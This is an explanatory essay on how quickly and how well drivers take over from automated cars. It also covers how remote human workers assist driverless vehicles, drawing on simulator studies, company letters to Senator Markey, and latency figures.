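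Practice had a larger effect than most alerts. Drivers took over about one second sooner the second time than the first. They were also about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request, for example from the weather or the regular timing of requests. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend prioritizing driver preparation and training over new alerts.

But part of the gain from practice may come from having already met the same hazard, as with a fallen tree in a simulator. An owner who takes over at the end of every motorway trip will learn the sound of the alert and the feel of the controls, but not how to handle a new hazard.

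### Why more time leads to slower takeovers

In experiments that varied the time budget, drivers with a long budget took control an average of 1.35 seconds later than drivers with a short one. Zhang and colleagues cite one experiment in which drivers who had to brake when a red stop sign appeared took 0.87 seconds, and another in which drivers with a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds.

The second group could surely have found the brake in less than 20 seconds. Zhang and colleagues explain the difference between the groups by distinguishing ability from motivation, as the psychologist Heikki Summala did for braking in ordinary driving. A driver who sees no danger has no reason to respond as fast as she can. She may finish her sentence, check the mirrors and adjust her seat before she takes the wheel.

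In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when there was no emergency, after either reading a newspaper or monitoring the system. The readers took longer, and their times varied more. According to Eureka Magazine's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds at 70 mph. A car at that speed would travel about 800 metres in the time the slowest driver needed.

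Another explanation comes from models in which a driver acts once she has gathered enough evidence that she must. An obstacle that is quickly growing larger in her view provides this evidence faster than a distant one. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites a review in which McDonald and colleagues consider these models the most promising account of takeovers and find that drivers respond to takeovers much as they do to emergencies in manual driving.

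Part of the pattern may also be an artefact of how researchers calculate averages. If the car reaches the obstacle after three seconds, no driver can record a takeover time of four seconds. Participants who don't respond drop out of the average, so a short time budget can lower the average partly by excluding slow drivers.

The effect is not the same in every experiment. Liang and colleagues list six studies that tested more than one budget and reported exact averages:

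| Speed | Time budgets tested | Average takeover times |
|---|---|---|
| 120 km/h | 5 and 7 s | 2.10 and 2.89 s |
| 110 km/h | 4 and 8 s | 2.28 and 2.80 s |
| 97 km/h | 4 and 7 s | 1.75 and 1.79 s |
| 72 km/h | 4.5 and 7.5 s | 2.07 and 1.91 s |
| 64 km/h | 5, 8 and 10 s | 2.05, 2.45 and 2.60 s |
| 60 km/h | 3, 7, 11 and 15 s | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 s |

In most of the studies, drivers who had more time were slower to take over, but they usually used less than half of the extra time. In the first row, drivers with two extra seconds were 0.8 seconds slower, which left them 1.2 more seconds for the manoeuvre.

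An average takeover time is therefore longer than the minimum that many drivers need, because they could have acted sooner if they had seen a reason to. It is also too short for some drivers, since about half or slightly fewer will take longer. If a manufacturer cut its time budget to the average of 2.72 seconds, drivers would have to hurry, and the slower ones would run out of time before they took over.

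### How long should the budget be?

Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers with short time budgets responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Earlier reviews that they summarise suggested that a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds and that ten seems adequate. Weaver and DeLucia, however, found only weak evidence that short budgets make takeovers worse. Many experiments compared budgets only two or three seconds apart, so they may have missed the effect of a much longer one.

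Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles on takeovers and propose a simple way to set the budget:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer is the time a driver has left for the manoeuvre after her first input. The average buffer, calculated from the time budgets that ten studies recommended, is 6.0 seconds, compared with an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. On these figures, a driver needs more than twice as long to deal with the situation as to start responding to it.

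The calculation is only as reliable as the recommendations it uses, which ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. In eight of the eleven studies that Liang and colleagues list, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one the researchers had tested. Researchers who test budgets of four and seven seconds and recommend seven have shown that seven is better than four, but ten might have been better still.

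A longer time budget probably helps only up to a point. Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which takeovers improve as the budget grows and then get worse. A driver who receives a request long before anything goes wrong may think it is a false alarm and ignore it. They describe the relationship only qualitatively and give no formula for the best budget, which may also depend on the driver, since one study found that elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

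Zhang and colleagues would therefore like the car to adjust the time budget to the driver and the traffic. If a camera detects that the driver is holding a tablet, the system could request a takeover earlier. This works well for the end of a motorway, which the map shows miles ahead. It is harder with a crash around the next bend, because the system can't give the driver ten seconds if it detects the obstacle only five seconds away. They also suggest longer-range sensors and cars that warn each other, but these would help only if one of the cars recognised the hazard.

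### The slowest drivers

Whether a time budget is safe depends mostly on the slowest drivers. Takeover times are usually right-skewed, with most close together and a few much longer. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, the median was 3.5 seconds and the slowest driver took 6.7 seconds. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that Eriksson and Stanton want designers to consider the range of takeover times as well as the average.

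A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a normal bell curve, has this skewed shape. Suppose the median takeover time is 3 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithms is 0.5. On a bell curve, 95% of values lie below the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations, so the 95th percentile is:

3 × *e*^(1.645 × 0.5) ≈ 6.8 seconds

To find the share of drivers who need more than 10 seconds, we calculate how far 10 lies above the median on the logarithmic scale:

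(ln 10 − ln 3) ÷ 0.5 ≈ 2.41

If takeover times follow a bell curve, about 0.8% of them, or roughly one in 125, would be longer than 10 seconds, which is 2.41 standard deviations above the mean. A fleet that issued 10,000 takeover requests a day would then have about 80 with no response after 10 seconds, the minimum that a UN regulation gives drivers before the car may begin to stop by itself.

At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in 10 seconds. Suppose a stationary obstacle is that far away when the takeover request comes, and the car keeps its speed until the driver acts. The median driver responds after 3 seconds and has about 253 metres left. She can stop in 217 metres with moderate braking of 3 metres per second squared. The driver at the 95th percentile has only about 114 metres left. She can still stop, but must brake nearly twice as hard, at about 5.7 metres per second squared, and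 has hardly any time to consider whether braking is the right response.

These parameters are assumptions, and the share of very slow takeovers depends heavily on them. In the next table, the median stays at 3 seconds and only the spread changes.

| Standard deviation of the logarithms | 95th percentile | Takeovers over 7 s | Takeovers over 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.8 s | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 6.8 s | 4.5% | 0.8% |
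| 0.7 | 9.5 s | 11.3% | 4.3% |

The median alone would not distinguish these cases, although the last has more than 30 times as many takeovers longer than 10 seconds as the first. Zhang and colleagues found that groups with longer average times also had a wider spread, with a correlation of 0.82, so an average gives some idea of the tail. A lognormal curve fitted their data better than a normal one, but the data were averages from different conditions, so individual drivers' times may not follow the same curve.

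Zhang and colleagues say that their analysis cannot show how likely a crash is or which time budget is safe. An experiment with 20 people will probably not include the slowest driver in a thousand. Researchers would need thousands of takeovers to observe such a driver, and they would have to publish every individual time, as Zhang and colleagues ask.

### Sleepy, practised and inattentive drivers

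Takeover times for sleeping drivers don't belong on the same curve as those for drivers who are awake. If one request in 200 reached a sleeping driver who didn't respond within 10 seconds, the share of takeovers over 10 seconds in the first lognormal example would rise from 0.8% to about 1.3%. A better alert that cut the median for awake drivers from 3 to 2.5 seconds would reduce the share of them who take more than 10 seconds to about 0.3%, but the 0.5% of requests that reach sleeping drivers would still get no response within that time.

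Experiments provide little evidence about such drivers. In the few studies that Zhang and colleagues could compare, people who had their eyes closed before the request took 1.19 seconds longer than alert drivers with no other task. Participants asked to close their eyes are not necessarily asleep, though, so drivers who are asleep may take much longer. Most studies did not record drowsiness or how long the automation had been driving, so the meta-analysis could not include either. In the typical experiment above, the automation has been driving for a minute at most, which is far too short for boredom to make the participant sleepy.

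Many simulator results look better than a first takeover on the road would, because participants repeat the task. In 92 of the 129 studies, each participant experienced several conditions. Participants also know that they are being watched and that the researchers have almost certainly planned an event, whereas a commuter may have used the system for months without an urgent request to take over.

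There are also reasons to expect faster takeovers on the road. People in a simulator know that they can't get hurt, which may make them less eager to respond. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers recorded in real cars. These took an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in Zhang and colleagues' analysis. But if the drivers were professional testers who were watching the road, as is usual in such trials, we can learn little from their times about how quickly an owner would take over while answering email.

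Only five of the 129 studies used real cars. The type of simulator made no significant difference to takeover time, which is mildly reassuring, but this is weak evidence about real driving because the researchers grouped the real cars with the most realistic simulators. Zhang and colleagues think the direction of the effects may carry over to real driving even if the exact times do not. That seems reasonable for handheld devices, because a driver has to put down a phone in a real car too, but less certain for time budgets, because their effect depends on how much danger the driver feels.

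Shi used a more realistic method, known as Wizard of Oz. Participants sat in the driver's seat of a real car and believed that a Level 3 system was driving, while a second driver controlled the car from the back. They took over faster, and kept a longer time to collision, when their previous activity was mentally demanding in similar ways to driving. This supports the small effect in Shi and Bengler's meta-analysis and extends it to one measure of takeover quality. However, the studies concerned traffic jams, where a car travels far fewer metres during a slow response than it would at 130 km/h.

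Recordings of ordinary drivers avoid the artificial setting, but takeovers in them are harder to time. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* examines Level 2 cars, whose drivers often intervene without any request. The researchers therefore start from the logged moment when the automation disengaged and measure back to the driver's first action before it. This can show how a driver prepares to take control, but not how long she would have taken to respond to an alert while looking at her phone.

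## Can a driver who has just taken over work out what to do?

Drivers usually start to steer or brake within about three seconds of a takeover request, but they may not yet understand the situation. *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* (Lu, 2020) cites an experiment in which drivers could take the wheel quickly while they still had a poor understanding of the traffic. Regaining control and understanding the scene are therefore separate steps, and much of the research has timed only how quickly drivers regain control.

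### In control but out of the loop

Situation awareness means perceiving one's surroundings, understanding them and foreseeing what will happen next. For example, a driver sees a van in her mirror, understands that it is catching up, and foresees that it will be beside her when she wants to change lanes. If she doesn't see the van, she can't tell that it is catching up or foresee where it will be.

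Researchers also describe drivers as in or out of the loop. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, use definitions by Natasha Merat and colleagues:

- **In the loop:** the driver controls the car and monitors the situation.
- **On the loop:** she monitors the situation without controlling the car.
- **Out of the loop:** she does not monitor the situation, whether or not she controls the car.

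A Level 3 user is allowed to read while the system drives, and while reading she is out of the loop. When she takes the wheel, she has physical control at once, but by these definitions she stays out of the loop until she is also following what happens on the road. Merat and colleagues regard the three states as points on a continuum, so she may return to the loop gradually.

A driver's eyes return to the road quickly. Louw (2017), in *The Human Factors of Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, used simulated fog and other tasks to cut drivers off from the road to different degrees. Differences in where the groups looked disappeared within three seconds of the fog clearing. In critical events, the drivers who had been further out of the loop still took over later, but they steered and braked no worse afterwards.

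In one of these events, 19 drivers crashed and 54 did not. Louw suggests that safety may depend less on taking over quickly than on acting before the gap to the car ahead has closed too far. A driver who responds in two seconds can still be too late if that car is already close.

### What the experiments ask drivers to do

A takeover time is evidence about a driver's reasoning only if the driver had to reason. Soares and colleagues reviewed 36 simulator papers and listed the events that made drivers take over. The review doesn't use Rasmussen's levels, so those in the last column below are inferred from its short descriptions of the events. Some papers appear in several rows.

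| Takeover event | Papers | What the driver usually needs |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked lane, roadworks or lane reduction | 20 | Rule: brake or change lanes |
| Missing or faded lane markings | 9 | Skill: keep steering |
| Slow or braking vehicle ahead | 7 | Rule: brake or overtake |
| Sensor failure or system shutdown | 6 | Skill: resume steering |
| Poor visibility in bad weather | 5 | Rule: slow down |
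| Vehicle cutting in | 4 | Rule: brake |
| New or diverging lanes | 3 | Rule: take the lane for the route |
| Pedestrian, dog or cyclist crossing | 3 | Rule: brake |
| Gust of wind | 3 | Skill: correct the steering |
| Change of road or traffic conditions | 2 | Probably a rule |

None of these events clearly requires a driver to restate her goal and invent a plan. Most drivers already know how to get round a stopped car, although some roadworks could require this if the cones contradicted the road markings.

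Yan, Pichen and colleagues (2024), in *Compilation of suitable safety indicators for the evaluation of Human-Machine Interaction*, found a similar pattern in 38 papers, some of which may be the same ones. A blocked road triggered the takeover in 21 of the 38. Yet when the researchers asked 12 specialists which Level 3 situations were critical for safety, most suggested unexpected events that the automation cannot handle, which the experiments hardly tested.

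In *Engaging with Highly Automated Driving*, Louw, Merat and Jamson also noted that most studies tested only immediate control of the car, and they tried to add a decision to the task. Their 16 participants followed another car along a simulated motorway, either driving themselves or using automation for a minute. The car ahead then changed lanes and revealed a stationary vehicle 6.5 seconds away. In some runs participants could pass the stationary vehicle on either side, and in others its colour determined which side they had to take.

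Drivers obeyed the colour rule in at least 98% of cases, and nobody crashed. Having to apply the rule did not significantly change when they began to steer. They steered later after automated driving, even if they had been watching the road, and then changed lanes more sharply.

Louw and colleagues reasonably call the choice of side a tactical task in Michon's sense, but in Rasmussen's terms it is rule-based, because the experimenters supplied the rule beforehand. Each participant also encountered the stationary vehicle nine times. The result shows that people can apply a simple rule soon after taking over, but the participants did not have to work one out themselves.

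Experiments with ambiguous scenes get somewhat closer to a novel situation. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulated pedestrian walked towards the road and either became a hazard or did not. The two versions looked the same until the pedestrian reached the edge of the road, so drivers had to anticipate what might happen. When a hazard did develop, drivers using Level 2 automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later than manual drivers and came closer to a collision. Most manual drivers acted before they were forced to. But slowing down for a pedestrian is a familiar response, and drivers only had to decide whether to use it.

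Average takeover times therefore mostly measure how soon people begin a response they already know. For a novel situation, they are at best a minimum for the time a driver needs. Even known responses can fail. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, none of 32 drivers stayed in their lane when a simulated Level 2 system reached its limit in a bend.

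### Similar takeover times, different crash rates

Soares and colleagues also asked whether more complex experiments produced worse takeovers. They collected 150 average takeover times and sorted them into four groups by experimental conditions. Only 22 of the 150 came with a crash rate.

| Typical experiment | Average takeover time | Average crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| Basic simulator, usually no takeover request, often no other task | 1.55 s | 0% |
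| Realistic simulator, compulsory other task in about half | 2.64 s | 1.7% |
| Realistic simulator, compulsory other task in most | 2.54 s | 15.4% |
| Mid-range simulator, longest time budgets | 3.18 s | Not reported |

The two groups with realistic simulators had almost the same takeover time, but one group's crash rate was about nine times the other's. The comparison uses only 18 crash rates, from experiments that differed in many ways, so it can't show that the other task caused the crashes.

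"Complex" here describes the simulator, the alerts and the driver's other task, not how hard the road situation was to understand. An experiment in which a driver has to stop playing a game and steer round a broken-down car counts as complex, even though a broken-down car is a familiar problem.

The kind of hazard also matters. Yan and colleagues found that drivers took over slightly sooner for moving hazards, such as a braking car, than for stationary ones (2.32 seconds against 2.49), but they braked harder and came closer to a collision. A scene with both kinds, such as debris on the road and cars swerving around it, could make drivers hurry and give them more to keep track of.

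### Twenty seconds to judge the traffic

Lu measured how long people need to form a mental picture of ordinary traffic. Thirty-four participants watched animated clips, seen from a car travelling at about 100 km/h in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway, with four or six other cars around it. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each one, participants placed the other cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was faster or slower than their own.

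This is a version of a standard test of situation awareness, in which researchers blank the simulator screens and ask participants what was there. Critics object that the test relies heavily on memory, but scores on such tests predict how well people perform other tasks.

Participants' estimates of the number of cars improved with clip length up to about 7 seconds, and their estimates of the cars' positions improved up to about 12 seconds. Their judgements of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds. Lu's explanation is that people have to find the cars before they can track how they move. Eye recordings fit this explanation. Participants divided their attention about equally between the road and the mirrors early on, and later looked mostly at the road.

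Participants who felt they had had enough time were not measurably more accurate than those who did not. A driver's feeling of readiness may therefore be a poor guide to whether she has seen enough.

Drivers would probably take longer in real traffic, because no car in the clips changed lane or speed, and the participants, from an engineering university, had not been reading beforehand. But the times could also be too long, because a driver doesn't need to work out where every car is before she can act. She can often ignore one far behind her, and Lu cites earlier work in which people remembered the most dangerous cars best.

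In a second experiment, 32 people watched similar clips and then chose whether to do nothing, brake, move left or move right. In some clips a car ahead was slowing to a stop. After nine seconds of viewing, participants chose correctly in only 75% of these dangerous scenes, though they had just four familiar options. When they had only one second to look, the hazard ahead also kept them from checking the rear-view mirror, which they would need to do before swerving.

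Lu also cites a simulator study of foresight by Samuel and colleagues, in which drivers needed at least eight seconds after taking over from automation to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as they did when driving themselves. That is well under the twenty seconds for relative speeds, but much longer than it takes to put both hands on the wheel.

### Watching the obstacle and hitting it

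More time to look does not help if the driver thinks she has nothing to do. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested this with real cars on a track in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. Seventy-six drivers supervised what they believed was a reliable Level 2 system, though a hidden second driver was helping to control the car. They followed another car at up to 70 km/h for 30 minutes without trouble. The lead car then moved aside and revealed an inflatable car or a garbage bag in their lane. Their car did not brake or warn them.

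Twenty-one of the 76 drivers hit the object while looking at it. Pipkorn and colleagues, who analysed the same drives, report that drivers could first see the object about 11 seconds before reaching it, but the car ahead then hid it until they were about three seconds, or 60 metres, away. That was enough time for the other 55 drivers to avoid it.

The researchers had told participants that the system might not react to objects in the lane, and most participants had received detailed classroom training on its limits. Even so, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act, and 77% said they had realised too late, or not at all, that they needed to do something. Drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed about as often as those who did not, and some drivers without this requirement never touched the wheel before the impact.

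These drivers saw the obstacle but wrongly expected the car to deal with it. A driver has to understand what her own car will do as well as what is on the road, and half an hour of faultless automated driving seems to have shaped these drivers' expectations of the car more than the instructions did. Only drivers who reported high trust in the system crashed, but they gave these ratings afterwards, so the crash itself may have influenced their answers.

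Drivers are sometimes right to leave the problem to the car. In *Do you trust me?*, participants spent a couple of hours in an apparently automated car on public roads before a hazard suddenly appeared. The car swerved safely around it, and most participants did not intervene. From the driver's seat, the first moments might look much like those of the earlier experiment, in which waiting led to a crash.

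Training seems to help with limits that a designer can describe, but it is less clear that it helps when neither the designer nor the driver has foreseen the problem. In *Driver Gaze Behaviour* (DeGuzman, 2019), 16 drivers trained to anticipate some failures put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner for those failures than for unpredictable ones. Information in a manual may not be enough even for a known fault. In the Level 2 simulator study above, 25 of 32 drivers failed to override false emergency braking with the accelerator, although half of the 32 had received information like that in the car's manual.

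A Level 3 takeover request should remove the main misunderstanding, because it makes clear that the driver has to act. If no request comes, she has even less chance than Victor's participants, because she may not be watching the road.

### Less practice for harder cases

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to people. Operators therefore get the cases that were too difficult for the designers, often when something has already gone wrong. These cases require more skill than routine work, but the automation has taken over the routine work that gave operators practice.

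The operator also knows less about the current state of the plant, because she has not been controlling it. Better automation makes this worse, since it fails less often and gives her fewer chances to learn. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training operators.

The argument applies quite well to driving, but it combines two difficulties, the loss of skill over years and the loss of awareness within minutes. The experiments mostly show the loss of awareness. Louw and colleagues' participants were slower to steer after one minute of automation, which is too short a time to forget how to drive.

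There is less direct evidence that drivers lose their skills. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* lists skill degradation among the known problems of supervising automation, but this is a summary of earlier work rather than a measurement. People who drove more frequently were better at judging the positions and speeds of other cars in Lu's clips. This fits the idea that practice matters, but it doesn't show that automation made anyone worse, and people with good spatial skills may drive more.

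Airline pilots have used automation for much longer than drivers have. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their manual control was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with the thinking involved in flying by hand, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. If drivers are similar, an owner who has used automation for years may steer well but be slow to notice what is wrong.

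There are two good objections to applying this to cars. Owners of today's systems still drive themselves on most trips, so they keep practising. Drivers also rarely meet spilled loads or fallen trees, so automation can't take away much practice with them. I think the second objection is only partly right, because drivers use ordinary skills to solve unusual problems. Someone who has judged thousands of gaps and predicted what thousands of other drivers would do can use that experience at a blocked road, even if she has never seen one like it.

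### A lorry sheds its load

Suppose a woman is reading while a Level 3 car drives her along a motorway at 100 km/h. Around a bend, a lorry has spilled timber and sacks across both lanes. There are no police yet. Some drivers have stopped, and a few are driving past on the grass verge. The ADS detects stationary objects 300 metres ahead and issues a takeover request.

The table lists what the driver has to do to choose a plan. The times for vehicles come from Lu's clips, and the other times come from simulator studies that Lu cites. The times overlap and come from different experiments, so we can't add them up.

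| Step | Time since she began to respond or look |
|---|---|
| **Perceive** | |
| Look up from her reading | 0.5 s |
| Put her hands on the wheel | 1.5 s |
| Check the mirrors | 3 s |
| Know how many vehicles are nearby | About 7 s |
| Know where they are | Up to 12 s |
| Judge whether they are faster or slower than her car | 20 s or more |
| **Understand and foresee** | |
| Detect that someone may step out from behind the lorry | At least 8 s |
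| Realise why cars are on the grass, and that nobody official sent them there | No figure |
| Judge whether the verge is firm and level enough for her car | No figure |
| **Decide** | |
| Choose between stopping, waiting and following the others | No figure |
| Plan what to do if the car ahead gets stuck | No figure |

There is no figure for the steps that make the situation novel. The closest measurement for the decision comes from Lu's second experiment, where accuracy was 75% after nine seconds, but the options were simpler and the researchers had already listed them.

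At a constant 100 km/h, the car would reach the timber in 10.8 seconds. It needs about 129 metres to stop with moderate braking of 3 metres per second squared, so she has to start braking within about six seconds of the request. By then she may not know how many cars are around her. She can't work out in six seconds whether to cross the verge, and nothing in the experiments suggests that a better alert would change this.

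The driver may also be tempted to follow the car in front. When Louw and colleagues let participants choose a side, the participants went the same way as the car ahead in 96% of cases. Copying makes some sense, because a car that has crossed the verge shows that crossing is possible. But that car may have been a van with more ground clearance, and each vehicle that crosses leaves the grass softer for the next.

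### Slowing down before thinking

But she doesn't have to solve all of this before she acts. Braking for an obstacle is a familiar rule, and the ADS may be able to do it for her. If it starts braking at 3 metres per second squared when it issues the request, the car stops after about nine seconds, with about 170 metres to spare. She can then take her time, like the driver at the fallen tree.

A complete stop may be dangerous if fast traffic is coming up behind, but slowing down also gives the driver more time. If the car brakes to 30 km/h at the same rate and then holds that speed, it reaches the timber about 28 seconds after the request instead of 10.8. That is longer than the longest clip in Lu's experiment, and the driver could still stop within about 12 metres once she decided to.

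The system can also warn the driver before it is clear that she will have to take over. Lu tested this with 41 drivers in a simulator. Twelve seconds before a zebra crossing, the car prompted them to watch the road, and it issued a takeover request only if pedestrians actually crossed. With the early prompt, drivers looked up and took over better than with the takeover request alone, and they reported a lower workload. Spilled timber is not on any map, but brake lights or a sudden queue could trigger the same kind of warning.

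Once the car has slowed or stopped, the driver has a considerable advantage over a remote worker because she is there. She can look out of every window, hear whether an engine is still running, and see how deeply the wheels of the car ahead sink into the grass. She can also open the window and ask another driver what happened. A remote worker would have to judge the verge through the vehicle's cameras.

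None of this helps if the ADS treats the cars on the verge as ordinary traffic and follows them, because she will still be reading when her car leaves the road.

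## What can a remote human contribute to a driverless vehicle?

If a driverless car reaches the spilled timber with nobody on board, nobody can get out and test the grass. The person who works out what to do may be in an office in Michigan or the Philippines, and she knows only what the vehicle sends her. Her advantages over the driver who was reading are that the car has often stopped by the time she sees the scene and that she deals with such scenes for a living.

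Much of what the public knows about this work dates from early 2026, when US Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven companies about it. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) compares their answers.

### From request to answer

A session begins when the ADS sends a request. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks do this in situations that would benefit from a person's judgement, such as an unusual road closure. Motional's robotaxis first come to a safe stop, then send a description of the situation and a proposed plan. A Waymo car may send a request even when its software could confidently proceed, and it keeps making its own decisions while it waits. Waymo claims in its letter to Markey that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests itself before anyone answers.

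Waymo's system passes the request to an available worker who has passed a test for that kind of question. She sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected, and she can rewind the video, according to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024). If the video shows a barrier that is missing from the 3D picture, she knows the software has missed it. Zoox's workers can also hear audio from the vehicle and see its planned next move.

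She then answers in one of three ways, which leave her different amounts of freedom.

| Type of answer | Example | What the worker supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Approve Motional's proposed plan, or answer a yes-or-no question | One fact, or a verdict on one plan |
| Choose | Tell a Waymo which lane a confusing row of cones closes | An interpretation |
| Propose a path | Draw a route around an obstacle | A plan |

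The ADS compares the remote worker's answer with what its sensors detect and decides whether to act on it. Waymo describes a case in which a worker suggested a route and the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter that route. Once the road was clear, the car reversed to make space, the worker suggested that it rejoin the road, and it did. May Mobility's system can also adjust a suggestion or delay carrying it out. If the worker can't resolve the problem, the vehicle stays where it is and the company may send someone to help in person.

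### Which part of the reasoning is human?

In Rasmussen's terms, the ADS has to detect that its rules may not fit the situation, and it usually selects the question to send to the remote worker. The worker supplies an interpretation and sometimes a plan. The ADS then steers and brakes, and it is solely responsible for avoiding anything that moves into its path.

In the spilled timber case, the software might locate every plank and every car on the verge without inferring that the load fell off minutes ago and that no official directed the traffic onto the grass. A remote operator could probably work this out from the video, but how much that helps depends on what she is asked. If she is asked whether the verge is free of obstacles, she may correctly answer "yes", and the car may then sink into soft ground. If she can propose a path or keep the car waiting, she can use what she knows about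 wet grass and recovery crews.

To answer a yes-or-no question, the remote worker mostly has to recognise something, which is rule-based performance. Drawing a path round the timber is closer to the driver's reasoning at the fallen tree. The companies describe both tasks as giving advice, although they require quite different kinds of thinking.

Practice helps her with either. In February 2026, Waymo reported about 70 workers on duty at any time, which would take roughly 294 people working 40 hours a week. The fleet in the earlier illustration drove 4 million miles a week and met about 400 unfamiliar situations. If the 294 people shared these equally, each would deal with one or two a week, compared with about one a year for an ordinary driver. A closure that is new to almost every driver may therefore be familiar to a remote worker.

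A remote worker can help only if the ADS sends a request, because Waymo's workers do not monitor the cars for trouble. If the ADS misreads a row of cones and sends no request, a worker who could have read it correctly may never see it.

### Understanding a road through cameras

Good situation awareness may be hard to achieve at a distance, according to *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR). A remote worker perceives the road only through sensors, a network and a screen, and anything she fails to perceive will also be missing from her understanding and her predictions. The paper cites experiments from 2001 in which remote observers who relied on video did poorly at orienting themselves and identifying objects. Cameras have improved a great deal since then, but a remote worker still can't change her viewpoint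 by leaning forward, for example to see past a lorry.

Clare Mutzenich and colleagues at Royal Holloway, University of London, argued in 2021 that theories of situation awareness had neglected remote operators, who have to build a mental model of a place they are not in. In one study, they showed driving videos to ten people and asked them to describe what they had seen, what was happening and what might happen next. Participants answered in their own words because fixed questions restrict what people report. Ten people are too few to establish error rates, but the method is relevant because remote assistance relies heavily on fixed questions.

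The remote operator also usually starts out knowing nothing about the scene. An expert consulted for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) pointed out that remote operation makes financial sense only if the operator does other work between requests, such as monitoring the fleet. When a request arrives, she has to find out where the vehicle is, what it was trying to do and why it stopped.

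Lu's experiment with short traffic clips may be the best guide to how long a remote worker needs to understand the traffic around a vehicle. Participants were still getting better at judging the traffic after 20 seconds. They were looking at a screen, so the result may apply better to remote workers than to drivers. A worker who only has to say which lane is closed will need less time, because she can ignore most of the traffic. Waymo says only that its cars receive advice after "a matter of seconds" on average. It measures its workers on both speed and accuracy, so it has to decide how to balance the two.

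### Guiding or driving?

Remote driving is more demanding than answering a question, because the operator has to steer continuously from a delayed image without feeling the car move. In *Guiding, Not Driving*, Felix Tener and Joel Lanir of the University of Haifa design an interface that lets the operator give high-level commands while the vehicle handles the low-level manoeuvres. In earlier work, they interviewed 14 experts about situations in which automated vehicles would need help, then devised a set of commands meant to resolve most of those situations without manual control. They expect commands to reduce the operator's mental workload, since remote driving takes so much attention.

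This seems right for steering, which the machine does well and a remote person does badly. But a set of commands has the same weakness as the fixed list of decisions in NVIDIA's training data. If a situation requires an action outside the set, the worker may know what to do but have no command for it.

There is also little published evidence about which interface works best. Colley, Westhauser and colleagues noted in *Introducing ROADS* (2025) that researchers had suggested several interfaces but had not compared them. In their study, 23 people guided vehicles past roadworks by planning a path, guiding the trajectory or setting waypoints, with up to four vehicles needing help at once. By then, Waymo had been offering driverless rides for five years. Companies may have run such comparisons privately, but they do not mention any in their letters to Markey.

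### Thinking takes longer than the network

Markey's main technical concern was latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the worker. We can convert it to a distance:

distance = speed × (network delay + thinking time)

A vehicle travelling at 30 mph covers 13.4 metres per second. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives median one-way delays of about 150 milliseconds for workers in the United States and 250 for those abroad. The figures in the table are double these because an image has to reach the worker and the answer has to come back.

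| Source of delay | Time | Distance at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Network, worker in the United States | 0.3 s | 4 m |
| Network, worker abroad | 0.5 s | 7 m |
| May Mobility's worst reported one-way delay, doubled | 1 s | 13 m |
| A person thinking | 10 s | 134 m |

If Waymo moved all its overseas workers to the United States, it would save 0.2 seconds, or less than 3 metres of travel, on each exchange. A worker who thought for nine seconds instead of ten would save 13 metres. A faster network cannot make a person quick enough to choose a path for a car that is about to hit something, so the vehicle must usually slow down or stop while the worker thinks. Most of the companies gave Markey this answer. Zoox wrote that its workers do not have to respond in real time to avoid a collision, and Waymo said that the ADS is responsible for avoiding collisions.

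None of the seven companies says it relies on a distant person to brake. Markey's office warned that every millisecond counts when a vehicle is suddenly in danger, which would be a strong objection to a system that did. The office acknowledges in its report that no research has identified a delay that makes remote assistance dangerous, and the 300-millisecond figure it cites concerns remote driving.

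Delay can also matter because the worker answers a question about a scene that is already several seconds old. A pedestrian who was on the pavement may have stepped into the road. The final check by the ADS should deal with this, as it did in the example of the cyclist. The worst delays are also unknown, because Waymo did not say how much longer than the median its signals can take.

### What the seven companies disclosed

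The next table combines the companies' letters with their later replies to Markey's staff. No company disclosed how often its vehicles receive human help.

| Company | Where the workers are | One-way delay | Other gaps in its answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given | Number of workers; whether assistance had contributed to any incident |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms | Incidents; internal policies |
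| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 ms to the worker, 80 ms back | Number of workers |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | Exact locations; incidents |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not given | Incidents; internal policies |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 ms or 250 ms (medians) | Worst delay; incidents; internal policies |
| Zoox | United States | At worst 333 ms | Number of workers |

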